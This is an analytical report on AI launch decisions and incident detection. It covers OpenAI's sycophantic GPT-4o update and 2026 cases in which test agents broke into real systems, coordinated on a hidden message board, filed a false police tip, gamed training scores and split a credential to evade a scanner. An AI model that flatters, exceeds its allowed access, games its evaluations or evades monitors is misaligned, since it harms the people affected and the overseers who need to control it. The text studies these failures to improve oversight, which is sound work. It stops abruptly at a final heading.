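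## A launch in which good metrics outweighed testers' doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, but some of the company's expert testers had thought it felt slightly off. Four days after the release, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the decision in such detail that Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, compares it to a good outage postmortem. This is the clearest public case of an AI company weighing metrics against its testers' judgement just before a launch.

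### A reward for pleasing users

OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect qualities including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

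A small change in weighting can reverse which answer the training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the approval signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by 0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w, or 0.2 − 0.6w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds one third, so raising w from 0.30 to 0.35 would be enough to reverse the order.

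The thumbs data are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more suspicious of the thumbs-up and is not surprised that people give it to answers that bait them into further conversation. By Goodhart's law, training on thumbs-up ratings would make them a worse guide to whether an answer helped.

### Four kinds of checks

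Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and gave users only the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. The version OpenAI eventually released, known internally as HH, went through four kinds of checks.

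| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest scores |
| Hands-on testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers' sense of how the model behaves | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
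| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |

None of these checks tested specifically for sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, prohibited it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was still developing its own.

OpenAI was also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that research had not become part of the launch process. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have been a symptom of these problems rather than their cause, but the finding was a reason to doubt that more daily return visits were entirely good.

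OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update, despite its good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from trial users, and later called this the wrong decision.

A bigger trial would not have shown whether the new version was good for users. Suppose users compared the old and new versions 10,000 times and preferred the new one 52% of the time. Chance typically moves that figure by half a percentage point, so the preference would almost certainly be real. A million comparisons would only make it more certain that users preferred the new version.

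Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and that it set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the concern never left that channel. If so, managers needed a way to hear what their testers already knew more than they needed to put greater trust in hunches.

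Some warnings had reached OpenAI's leaders in March, when chief executive Sam Altman and others received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. It is unclear whether anyone mentioned them when OpenAI reviewed the April update.

### Four days in April

| Date in 2025 | Event |
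|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and late that night changes its standing instructions to limit the damage |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring an earlier version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Altman says the rollback is complete for free users |

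Paying users were to get the earlier version later on Tuesday, according to Fortune.

OpenAI reacted to ChatGPT's flattery much faster than Anthropic reacted to a bug that degraded Claude's answers for 30 days in the same year. The flattery was easier to notice, and users complained at once about how absurd it was. When one jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". A model that flattered people more subtly might have stayed in service much longer.

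Restoring the earlier version took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. This is the only point in the episode where reliability clearly competed with safety. OpenAI's choice is easy to defend because a botched rollback could have caused new problems, and the change to the instructions had already reduced the harm.

### The version that came back

OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March, known internally as GG. The company described GG as more balanced, but Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to return to an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

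This decision may be more revealing than the original launch, because sycophancy was by then a publicly acknowledged fault, yet measured gains in other areas still outweighed it. Managers may have judged GG's flattery mild enough to tolerate, in which case they knowingly accepted a risk.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can hardly explain most of the cases.

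Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a 24-year-old woman who killed herself in July 2025, more than two months after the rollback. To show how the model changed around the April update, the lawyers quote a reply from 21 April in which ChatGPT took her side in a family quarrel without knowing the circumstances. The release of HH began three days later, so if the date is correct, the reply must have come from an earlier version, which fits the Times's account of GG. These are a plaintiff's allegations, and a court would still have to decide what caused the death.

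### Approval and engagement

The figures that led to the April launch measured users' approval and return visits. Neither OpenAI nor the Times mentions uptime, response times or cost as a reason for launching. The case therefore supports the general claim that measured quantities outweigh unmeasured ones, but not the narrower claim that operational metrics displace safety signals.

This case also fits the strict definition of crowding out only loosely, because managers considered the testers' doubts but gave them too little weight. Since OpenAI says it launched because of the trial results, poor results would probably have stopped the launch. Attention to other measures may have caused harm earlier by delaying the sycophancy test, but there is no public record of what the people who could have finished it were doing instead.

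Lambert thinks the mistake was an honest one. Researchers learn to trust what they can measure, and with hundreds of scores available they can easily assume the scores cover everything important. Lambert also says people who train models' behaviour at several labs are not thinking about user retention at all. But by April 2025, OpenAI's product team had come to treat the share of people returning daily or weekly as an important measure. Both accounts can be true, because engineers may try only to make each version more helpful, but if flattery brings people back, managers who choose the version with the highest return rate will tend to choose a flattering one.

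OpenAI kept pursuing growth after the incident. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The company also missed its target of one billion weekly users by then, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

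Newsday reported that in December, Altman issued a "code red" memo calling for work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization. Reliability and user appeal together took priority over other products. The memo also asked for "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted. These signals include the choices people make when ChatGPT shows them two answers side by side, which it did millions of times a day.

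OpenAI had relied heavily on such choices to train GPT-4o. Early versions trained this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, according to another passage from the Journal quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Evidently, users could come to like a model much more even if it didn't become much more capable. Some employees had warned against overusing these choices in training, but engineers continued because the model was so popular.

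### What OpenAI promised

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. It said that indirect measurements or testers' impressions could be enough to stop a launch, even if the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing.

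There is good evidence that OpenAI built the tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, lists less sycophancy among the new model's main advances. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, reports that GPT-4o scored 14.5 on an offline test and the model that replaced it scored 5.2, a fall of 64%. Early A/B tests with users also measured sycophancy, which the April trial had missed. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that it fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

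The tests for emotional reliance that OpenAI announced in October 2025 also became part of its safety review before launches, according to its November *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*. Willison complains in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum* that OpenAI gives almost no detail about what these tests contain.

A new test does not show that OpenAI would now stop a launch because of a doubt that nobody can measure. The clearest evidence would be an update that OpenAI held back because its testers disliked it, even though it scored well. No such case seems to be public, but companies rarely announce cancelled launches, so this is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

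Outsiders have had no good way to check this promise. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former technology officials from US government agencies, noted three months after the incident that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also asked who had authorized the April release. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman has personally chosen which ChatGPT features go into production. If that is true, the promise depends heavily on how much Altman trusts the testers.

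Legal proceedings may eventually answer this question. In June 2026, investigators for 42 states demanded records on how OpenAI keeps users engaged and handles sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Eight states sued the company that October, partly over the alleged dangers of a highly agreeable chatbot, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026). Internal launch reviews from after May 2025 would be far better evidence than system cards.

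### How often testers are right

Testers' hunches are often wrong, so this case alone does not show that OpenAI should have trusted them. Lambert points out that many models feel odd and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. A company that stopped every launch that made somebody uneasy would delay many good updates, including some that make the model safer. People are also more likely to remember an ignored warning if it came true.

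Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos's view that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right. A company could test whether this is true of AI models by keeping a record. Before each launch, testers would write down whether they had doubts, what they thought was wrong and how confident they were, without seeing the A/B results. Other people would later judge whether the update had caused problems, using criteria set in advance and without knowing what the testers had said.

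Suppose such a record covered 40 updates, five of them bad, and that testers had doubted 12 updates, including four of the bad ones. Their recall would be 80% and their precision 33%, meaning that one in three doubted updates would be bad, compared with one in 28 of the others. If a delay would reveal the fault, it would be worth delaying a doubted update whenever a bad launch would do more than three times as much harm as a delay. Testers' doubts can therefore deserve a lot of influence even if two out of three are wrong.

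OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, too few to show how reliable each tester's doubts were. If a tester had raised one doubt and been right, the lower 95% confidence bound on how often their doubts were right would be only 5%. The company could learn faster by having testers rate every candidate version that reaches an A/B test, as long as the test also measures harm.

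Blocking launches creates another gap in the record, because nobody finds out whether a cancelled update would have been harmful. The opt-in "alpha" phase that OpenAI proposed after the incident could help, since volunteers could try some of the doubted versions. But volunteers are probably more experienced and less vulnerable than the average user, so a version that did them no harm might still be dangerous for others.

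OpenAI could also have postponed the April 2025 update for a few days to ask the testers what bothered them and run a rough test for sycophancy. A hunch needs to be right much less often to justify a short delay than to justify cancelling a launch.

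## Incidents that were logged but not noticed

OpenAI's testers had at least noticed something odd about the GPT-4o update. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers, in one case about seven months earlier. Both companies had recorded the agents' actions in detail, but for days or months nobody with the authority to act understood what had happened.

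### Time to detect

Time to detect is how long the responsible organization takes to notice an incident after it starts. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's later reports, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| What happened | Date in 2026 | Date noticed | What led to the discovery | Record that already existed |
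|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target | January | August | Staff were collecting transcripts for METR | Transcript of the run |
| Three other Claude models attacked real organizations | April at the earliest | 24 July | OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July | Transcripts of six runs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip | 18 July | Unpublished; police learned on 7 October | Unpublished | The tip, marked as spam in the website's records |
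| OpenAI's agents took control of an internal server | 26 June | 5 July | The server went down | A security alert on 27 June |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | A security alert on 19 July | Tens of thousands of messages between agents |
| The same internal server went down | Late on 4 July | 5 July | An automatic alert | None needed |

The last row is the only outage in these accounts, and neither company gives a typical time to detect outages, so the comparison is limited. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the day after the server went down, and engineers had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. The alert was slow compared with Google's paging rule, which would catch a total outage in under a minute, perhaps because the server supported research rather than customers and 4 July was a Saturday and a public holiday. Even so, OpenAI noticed the outage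 within about a day but took nine days to notice that agents controlled the same server.

Slow detection isn't peculiar to safety, as the three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 showed.

Anthropic's detection delays in 2026 depended largely on when OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Anthropic started looking two days after that disclosure and found three incidents at once, so any from early July would have seemed quick to detect and any from April slow. In the following weeks, Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The table leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, so the typical delay may be longer than these dates suggest.

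### Six runs among 141,006

The four break-ins by Claude models happened during capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking skill by asking a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

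In the most serious of the three cases found in July, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour. Anthropic took much longer to find out what its model had done, and the two affected organizations it managed to reach in July had not noticed anything.

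In Leveson's terms, the open internet connection was a hazard state. It existed in January and again in the later exercises, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it until late July.

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day. It had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search was so quick that the effort involved cannot explain the delay. Before OpenAI's disclosure, staff had no obvious reason to look for internet use in exercises they believed were sealed off.

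The usual monitoring also covered too little to find the incidents by chance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It does not give the sample size. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1% would have a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 10% would have a 47% chance. A 95% chance would require a sample of about 39%. The software would also have to detect the problem in the transcripts it reviewed.

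Misbehaviour is much easier to find when it is common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. A reviewer who read ten of the 43 runs at random would have had a 93% chance of finding at least one of the nine. AISI had also given the model internet access on purpose, as it usually did in such tests at the time, so its case is closer to knowingly accepting a risk, whereas Anthropic did not know the risk was there.

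A missing detector fits Anthropic's four incidents better than the other explanations for a neglected warning. The transcripts existed, but nothing had flagged them, so nobody had a warning to ignore. Anthropic had suitable detectors elsewhere. It later found that the classifiers protecting its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. It had left such safeguards off because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. But a detector that alerted a person without blocking anything would have left the measurement largely intact.

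Crowding out could have happened earlier, if people who might have built that detector were busy with higher-priority work. Anthropic does not say what they were doing or why it relied on samples. It blames the misconfiguration, the lack of live monitoring and too little review of transcripts and network logs. Any role for uptime or response times is therefore a weak inference.

### Why the first search missed a case

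Anthropic had to work out which runs might have had internet access before it could review them. It said in September that it had used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, so even a perfect review of the 141,006 selected runs could not have found an incident in that set.

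Staff found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, which was going to investigate independently. The transcripts recorded the January incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It first searched them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million (1.9%). Claude then read those, an arrangement similar to Anthropic's two-step classifiers for conversations. This scan also removed the weakness of the July search, because every transcript in the collection went through the first check.

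The scan found the four known incidents and no others as severe. This is encouraging but modest evidence that it would find an unknown incident. A scan that detected only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four, and Anthropic knew about these four before the scan began.

A reviewer can also read the right transcript and misunderstand it. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", partly because the models had written that they believed the internet was simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: recklessness, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

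The revised view came partly from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but it carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic tested new software that reads models' written reasoning after a run to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The same argument, that nothing real was at stake, would have led it to miss the Mythos 5 incident. The software caught the other incidents, and monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a company that had checked every transcript with the after-the-run software could still have concluded that Mythos 5 had done no harm.

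### What OpenAI's staff saw before the breach

At OpenAI, staff did see warnings. Agents in training and evaluation were supposed to work separately. But some had begun leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied their software, and the notes grew into a message board.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | No response reported |
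| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network | Responders traced the activity to an evaluation and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | The server was down, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Responders took it offline and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
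| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | Investigators traced it to the evaluation and, by the next day, to the break-in |

The agents generated a lot of traffic. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, about ten a minute. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or how well its safeguards had worked, so the dates of the company's responses come from OpenAI's own account.

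The team that saw the warning in May seems not to have passed it on. On 27 June, responders also identified the message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know in early July that the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. Like the complaint left in a support queue, the information did not reach the people who needed it. This failure resembles the structural secrecy at NASA.

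The June alert did lead to a decision, which was to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons. They may have misjudged the risk because they thought the agents could do no harm inside the test environment. They may instead have continued because OpenAI wanted the results, in which case the pressure to finish crowded out the warning. That pressure would have come from the evaluation schedule, not from an uptime target.

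The outage a week later offers the closest thing to a direct comparison. Agents had gained administrator control of the server on 26 June, the day before the security alert, so some evidence of it probably existed when responders first investigated. They found it only after the agents' heavy use had made the server unavailable, and then took the server offline within the day.

This supports the idea that outages get attention that safety signals do not, but the two investigations differed in what responders found as well as in what triggered them. In June, responders knew that agents were probing the network and leaving notes. In July, they also had proof that agents had created an unauthorized user and could run commands on the server. The same people might have stopped the June run if they had found similar evidence then.

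OpenAI's repair concentrated on the server and fixed the fault that caused the outage, but it did not fix the behaviour that had led the agents to find that fault. Engineers blocked the known weaknesses, removed a shared credential from new research jobs and reported a vulnerability to the software's maker. Evaluations resumed about a day and a half after the rebuilt server came online. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and built another message board the same day.

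Hugging Face noticed the break-in sooner. The attackers moved through its systems over a weekend, and according to METR it had cut off their access by Monday 13 July, two days after the first breach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that AI models sorted through its security alerts and that a combination of signals revealed the attack. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. It had a clearer reason to investigate than OpenAI did because its own systems were damaged, but its response still needed to be faster. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes, any day of the week.

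OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after the first breach. It concerned activity on OpenAI's own servers, and nobody had yet connected it with Hugging Face. An agent created another administrator account nearly five hours after the alert. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had left behind, and the two companies realized they might be investigating the same attack.

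Part of the delay in July occurred because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding agents rather than research. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate after it knew what to look for, so the estimate is stronger evidence of a gap in monitoring than of how quickly OpenAI would detect the next incident.

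Outside commentators have also focused on explanations other than uptime. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance and to warnings that staff missed. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. The company also acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

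OpenAI says the incident did not affect the availability of its products, so its customer-facing reliability charts could have shown normal service throughout an attack on another company. But there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI saw those charts and concluded that the agents were harmless.

### A false tip to the police

The tip to Philadelphia police came from a more ordinary test. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not include a description.

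Anthropic's instructions prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data. But they did not forbid the model to submit forms in general, according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). This gap resembles the flawed requirements that Leveson finds in software accidents. A better-behaved model would not have invented a witness statement, but a simple rule against submitting forms might have kept the statement from reaching the police.

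An Anthropic AI model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police. According to Fortune, the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later. They then found it in the records of the website that had received it, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that authorities criticized the company for taking so long to tell them.

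The published accounts do not separate the time Anthropic took to notice the tip from the time it took to tell anyone. If the company found the tip in early August, most of the delay came from reporting it, and somebody may have decided it could wait. If it found the tip in early October, it had no effective detector for this kind of behaviour. The September scan covered many evaluations outside cybersecurity, but it is unclear whether the scan included this run.

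Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases that had minimal real-world impact, such as models working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. The company considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins, which could explain why it treated the tip less urgently, if it knew about it early. But without the date of discovery, nobody outside the company can tell whether it accepted the risk or had no detector for it. Nothing in the accounts suggests that staff set the tip aside to work on reliability.

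Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This must have made some tests slower or less realistic, so the company did accept an operational drawback once it recognized the problem.

### Training environments that outpaced their reviewers

Anthropic's August account of its training is a closer example of reliability metrics crowding out safety signals than any of the individual incidents. Companies train agents in environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If an environment is faulty, a model may earn a high score by cheating, and training then makes it more likely to cheat again.

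To test how much faulty training environments matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other organizations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. The company's ordinary models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. Anthropic suspects that faulty environments contributed to the real incidents, but does not think they were the only cause.

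By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide what to do about each flag, and faults began to appear faster than staff could remove them.

A small difference in pace is enough to create a backlog. Suppose teams create 120 environments a week and reviewers can check 100. After 20 weeks, 400 are waiting, and a new one has to wait four weeks. The reviewers' weekly output still looks steady, but the company either delays training by a month or uses environments that nobody has checked.

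Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in training for longer. Anthropic does not say why the reviewers did this. Alert fatigue is one possibility, but these flags should have been more credible than those from a monitor searching for a one-in-a-million harm, because faulty environments were far more common. A later check found problems in over 10% of the environments in use. At that rate, if a monitor caught 90% of the faulty environments and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones, about half its flags would be correct.

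The reviewers may simply have made mistakes. They may also have felt pressure to approve environments quickly so that training could continue, in which case production would have crowded out safety. New environments are easy to count, while the harm from a bad one may not appear until a model misbehaves months later. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern, but Anthropic does not report that it rewarded anyone for producing environments or that reviewers lost time to other work. If the company hired too few reviewers and then increased production, the problem was capacity. To show that safety was crowded out, one would still need evidence that the money had gone to something easier to measure.

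Anthropic's explanation does not involve availability, response time or computing cost. Even on the most unfavourable reading, the measure competing with safety signals would be the output of the training programme.

### A freeze and 150 reassigned engineers

Anthropic also gave up speed for safety several times before it knew about any of the break-ins. In February, staff noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also adding many disclaimers to raise its honesty score. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the environments. Nobody had been harmed, and the first sign was only a strange habit in the model's comments. According to the crowding-out argument, a busy company would ignore this kind of signal.

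In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It did this partly because the backlog was growing and partly because it had discovered that some training runs had accidentally scored models on their written reasoning, which could teach them to hide it. Engineers rebuilt the system and the review process, and every environment that needed repair had to pass a new check before the company used it again.

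In the earlier example, a four-week freeze would clear the backlog of 400 environments. If teams then went back to making 120 a week and reviewers still checked 100, the backlog would return in 20 weeks. So the redesign was probably more important than the pause. Anthropic acknowledges that some faulty environments still get through.

That spring the company also moved roughly 150 product engineers to "security, reliability, and privacy" and paused most new features. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their former work, and most had done so by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) takes its account of the criteria from the company's blog, so it does not independently confirm them. It also notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI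 is stopping development.

These measures count against a simple version of the crowding-out argument, in which product goals always take priority, because the company took 150 engineers off its products. Reliability also appears in the same list as security and privacy. At least in this case, managers treated reliability as part of protecting the company and its users, as one would expect if reliability work and safety work help each other.

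The reassignments were mainly a response to threats Anthropic had already identified, such as attackers stealing a model. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those built by outside companies. The earliest incidents it found in July date from April, when it froze its environments and began its security campaign. No one noticed them that month, even though the company was paying less attention to product features.

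One possible reason the incidents went unnoticed is that other safety work competed for the same people. Removing unnecessary access to customer data takes an engineer's time away from reading evaluation transcripts, just as fixing slow responses does. But the lack of a detector could also explain why the incidents went unnoticed, even without such competition, because nobody suspected that the exercises were connected to the internet. METR's agreement with Anthropic allows it to interview employees who may share confidential information. Those employees could say whether anyone had proposed monitoring every evaluation before July and, if so, what the company chose to do instead.

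## Giving safety signals the force of an outage alert

OpenAI's responders let an evaluation continue after a security alert in June 2026, but took its server offline within a day when it stopped working the following week. An outage alert usually has a threshold, an engineer who has to respond and a standard fix. Companies could give safety signals all three, which would make them harder to ignore but also create new numbers for people to game.

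### Which safety problems suit an error budget

An SLO can work for wrong refusals much as it does for slow responses. The team running the example service, which handles 10 million conversations a day, might allow wrong refusals in 0.1% of them, or 300,000 over 30 days. One wrong refusal usually does little harm, and wrong refusals are common enough that chance hardly affects the total. The team can also sensibly use this budget, for example to try a stricter filter for a week.

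The server can't classify refusals as right or wrong, so people have to read a sample. If the service refuses 15,000 conversations a day and reviewers judge 60% of a random 400 to be wrong, the number of wrong refusals is about 9,000 a day, give or take 700. That is accurate enough to check against a limit of 10,000 a day. The server counts total refusals immediately, so that count can trigger the pager if a bad update makes it jump.

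A company can also set an SLO for safeguard downtime, as long as it measures the downtime separately for each channel. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of anything they would have flagged. Anthropic later had a model search the stored conversations, and staff who read the 62 most relevant found no clearly concerning misuse.

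An overall uptime target could easily have missed this gap. The platforms carried about 400,000 exchanges a day, which would be 0.04% of the traffic at a company handling a billion a day. Such a company could leave the whole channel unfiltered and still meet a 99.9% target. An absence of flags would not have revealed the gap either, because a channel with no filter produces no flags, just like a channel with no misuse. An automatic test that sent a forbidden request through every channel once an hour, and paged someone if the model answered it, would have worked much better.

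Error budgets are misleading for losses that must never occur. If the example service allowed itself 30 serious injuries a month and had recorded ten by the 20th, a product manager could use the remaining two thirds of the budget to justify a risky release. The team could also preserve its budget by finding fewer injuries. If its monitor detected only one in ten, ten recorded cases would mean about 100 real ones. A single confirmed injury should therefore trigger a response whatever the monthly total, and numerical targets should apply to the safeguards.

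### Who gets paged

The example service might use a scheme like this one:

| Signal | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed serious injury, or an agent acting on systems outside its task | Page at once and stop the feature or run | On-call safety engineer |
| The model answers a forbidden test request on any channel | Page at once | On-call reliability engineer |
| The monitor catches under 65% of planted test cases in a week | Ticket for the next working day | Head of the monitoring team |
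| Odd transcripts that nobody can explain | Written answer within two working days | A named safety researcher |

AI labs already have parts of such a system. After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic deployed a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

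OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews an agent's whole session. OpenAI built it after a model got past a security scanner by splitting an access credential into two pieces and rejoining them, steps that could each look acceptable alone. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. The user knows the task best but also wants it finished, so a serious alarm should probably go to someone else as well.

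Less dramatic signals depend on staff judgement. In an April 2026 report on the risks of its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said that employees report strange behaviour on Slack and then decide how much effort to spend investigating it. They are less likely to pursue failures that are rare and have "no clear path to a major negative incident". This is a reasonable use of limited time, but a tester's three odd transcripts would often fit that description. Under the scheme in the table, the company could still decide not to investigate, but a named person would have to write down why.

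Paging people for every safety flag would fail. Under Google's limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift, an on-call team can handle four a day. If only one flag in a thousand is real, the team would see a real one every 250 days on average, and would probably stop taking the pager seriously long before then.

Companies therefore filter the flags first, and some real warnings get lost. At Anthropic, a second stage discards 95% of one monitor's flags, then groups and summarizes the rest, so researchers see about 30 summaries a week. The monitor twice flagged Mythos Preview for deleting large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. Neither case reached the researchers, probably because the second stage focuses on more dangerous behaviour.

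### Planting known cases

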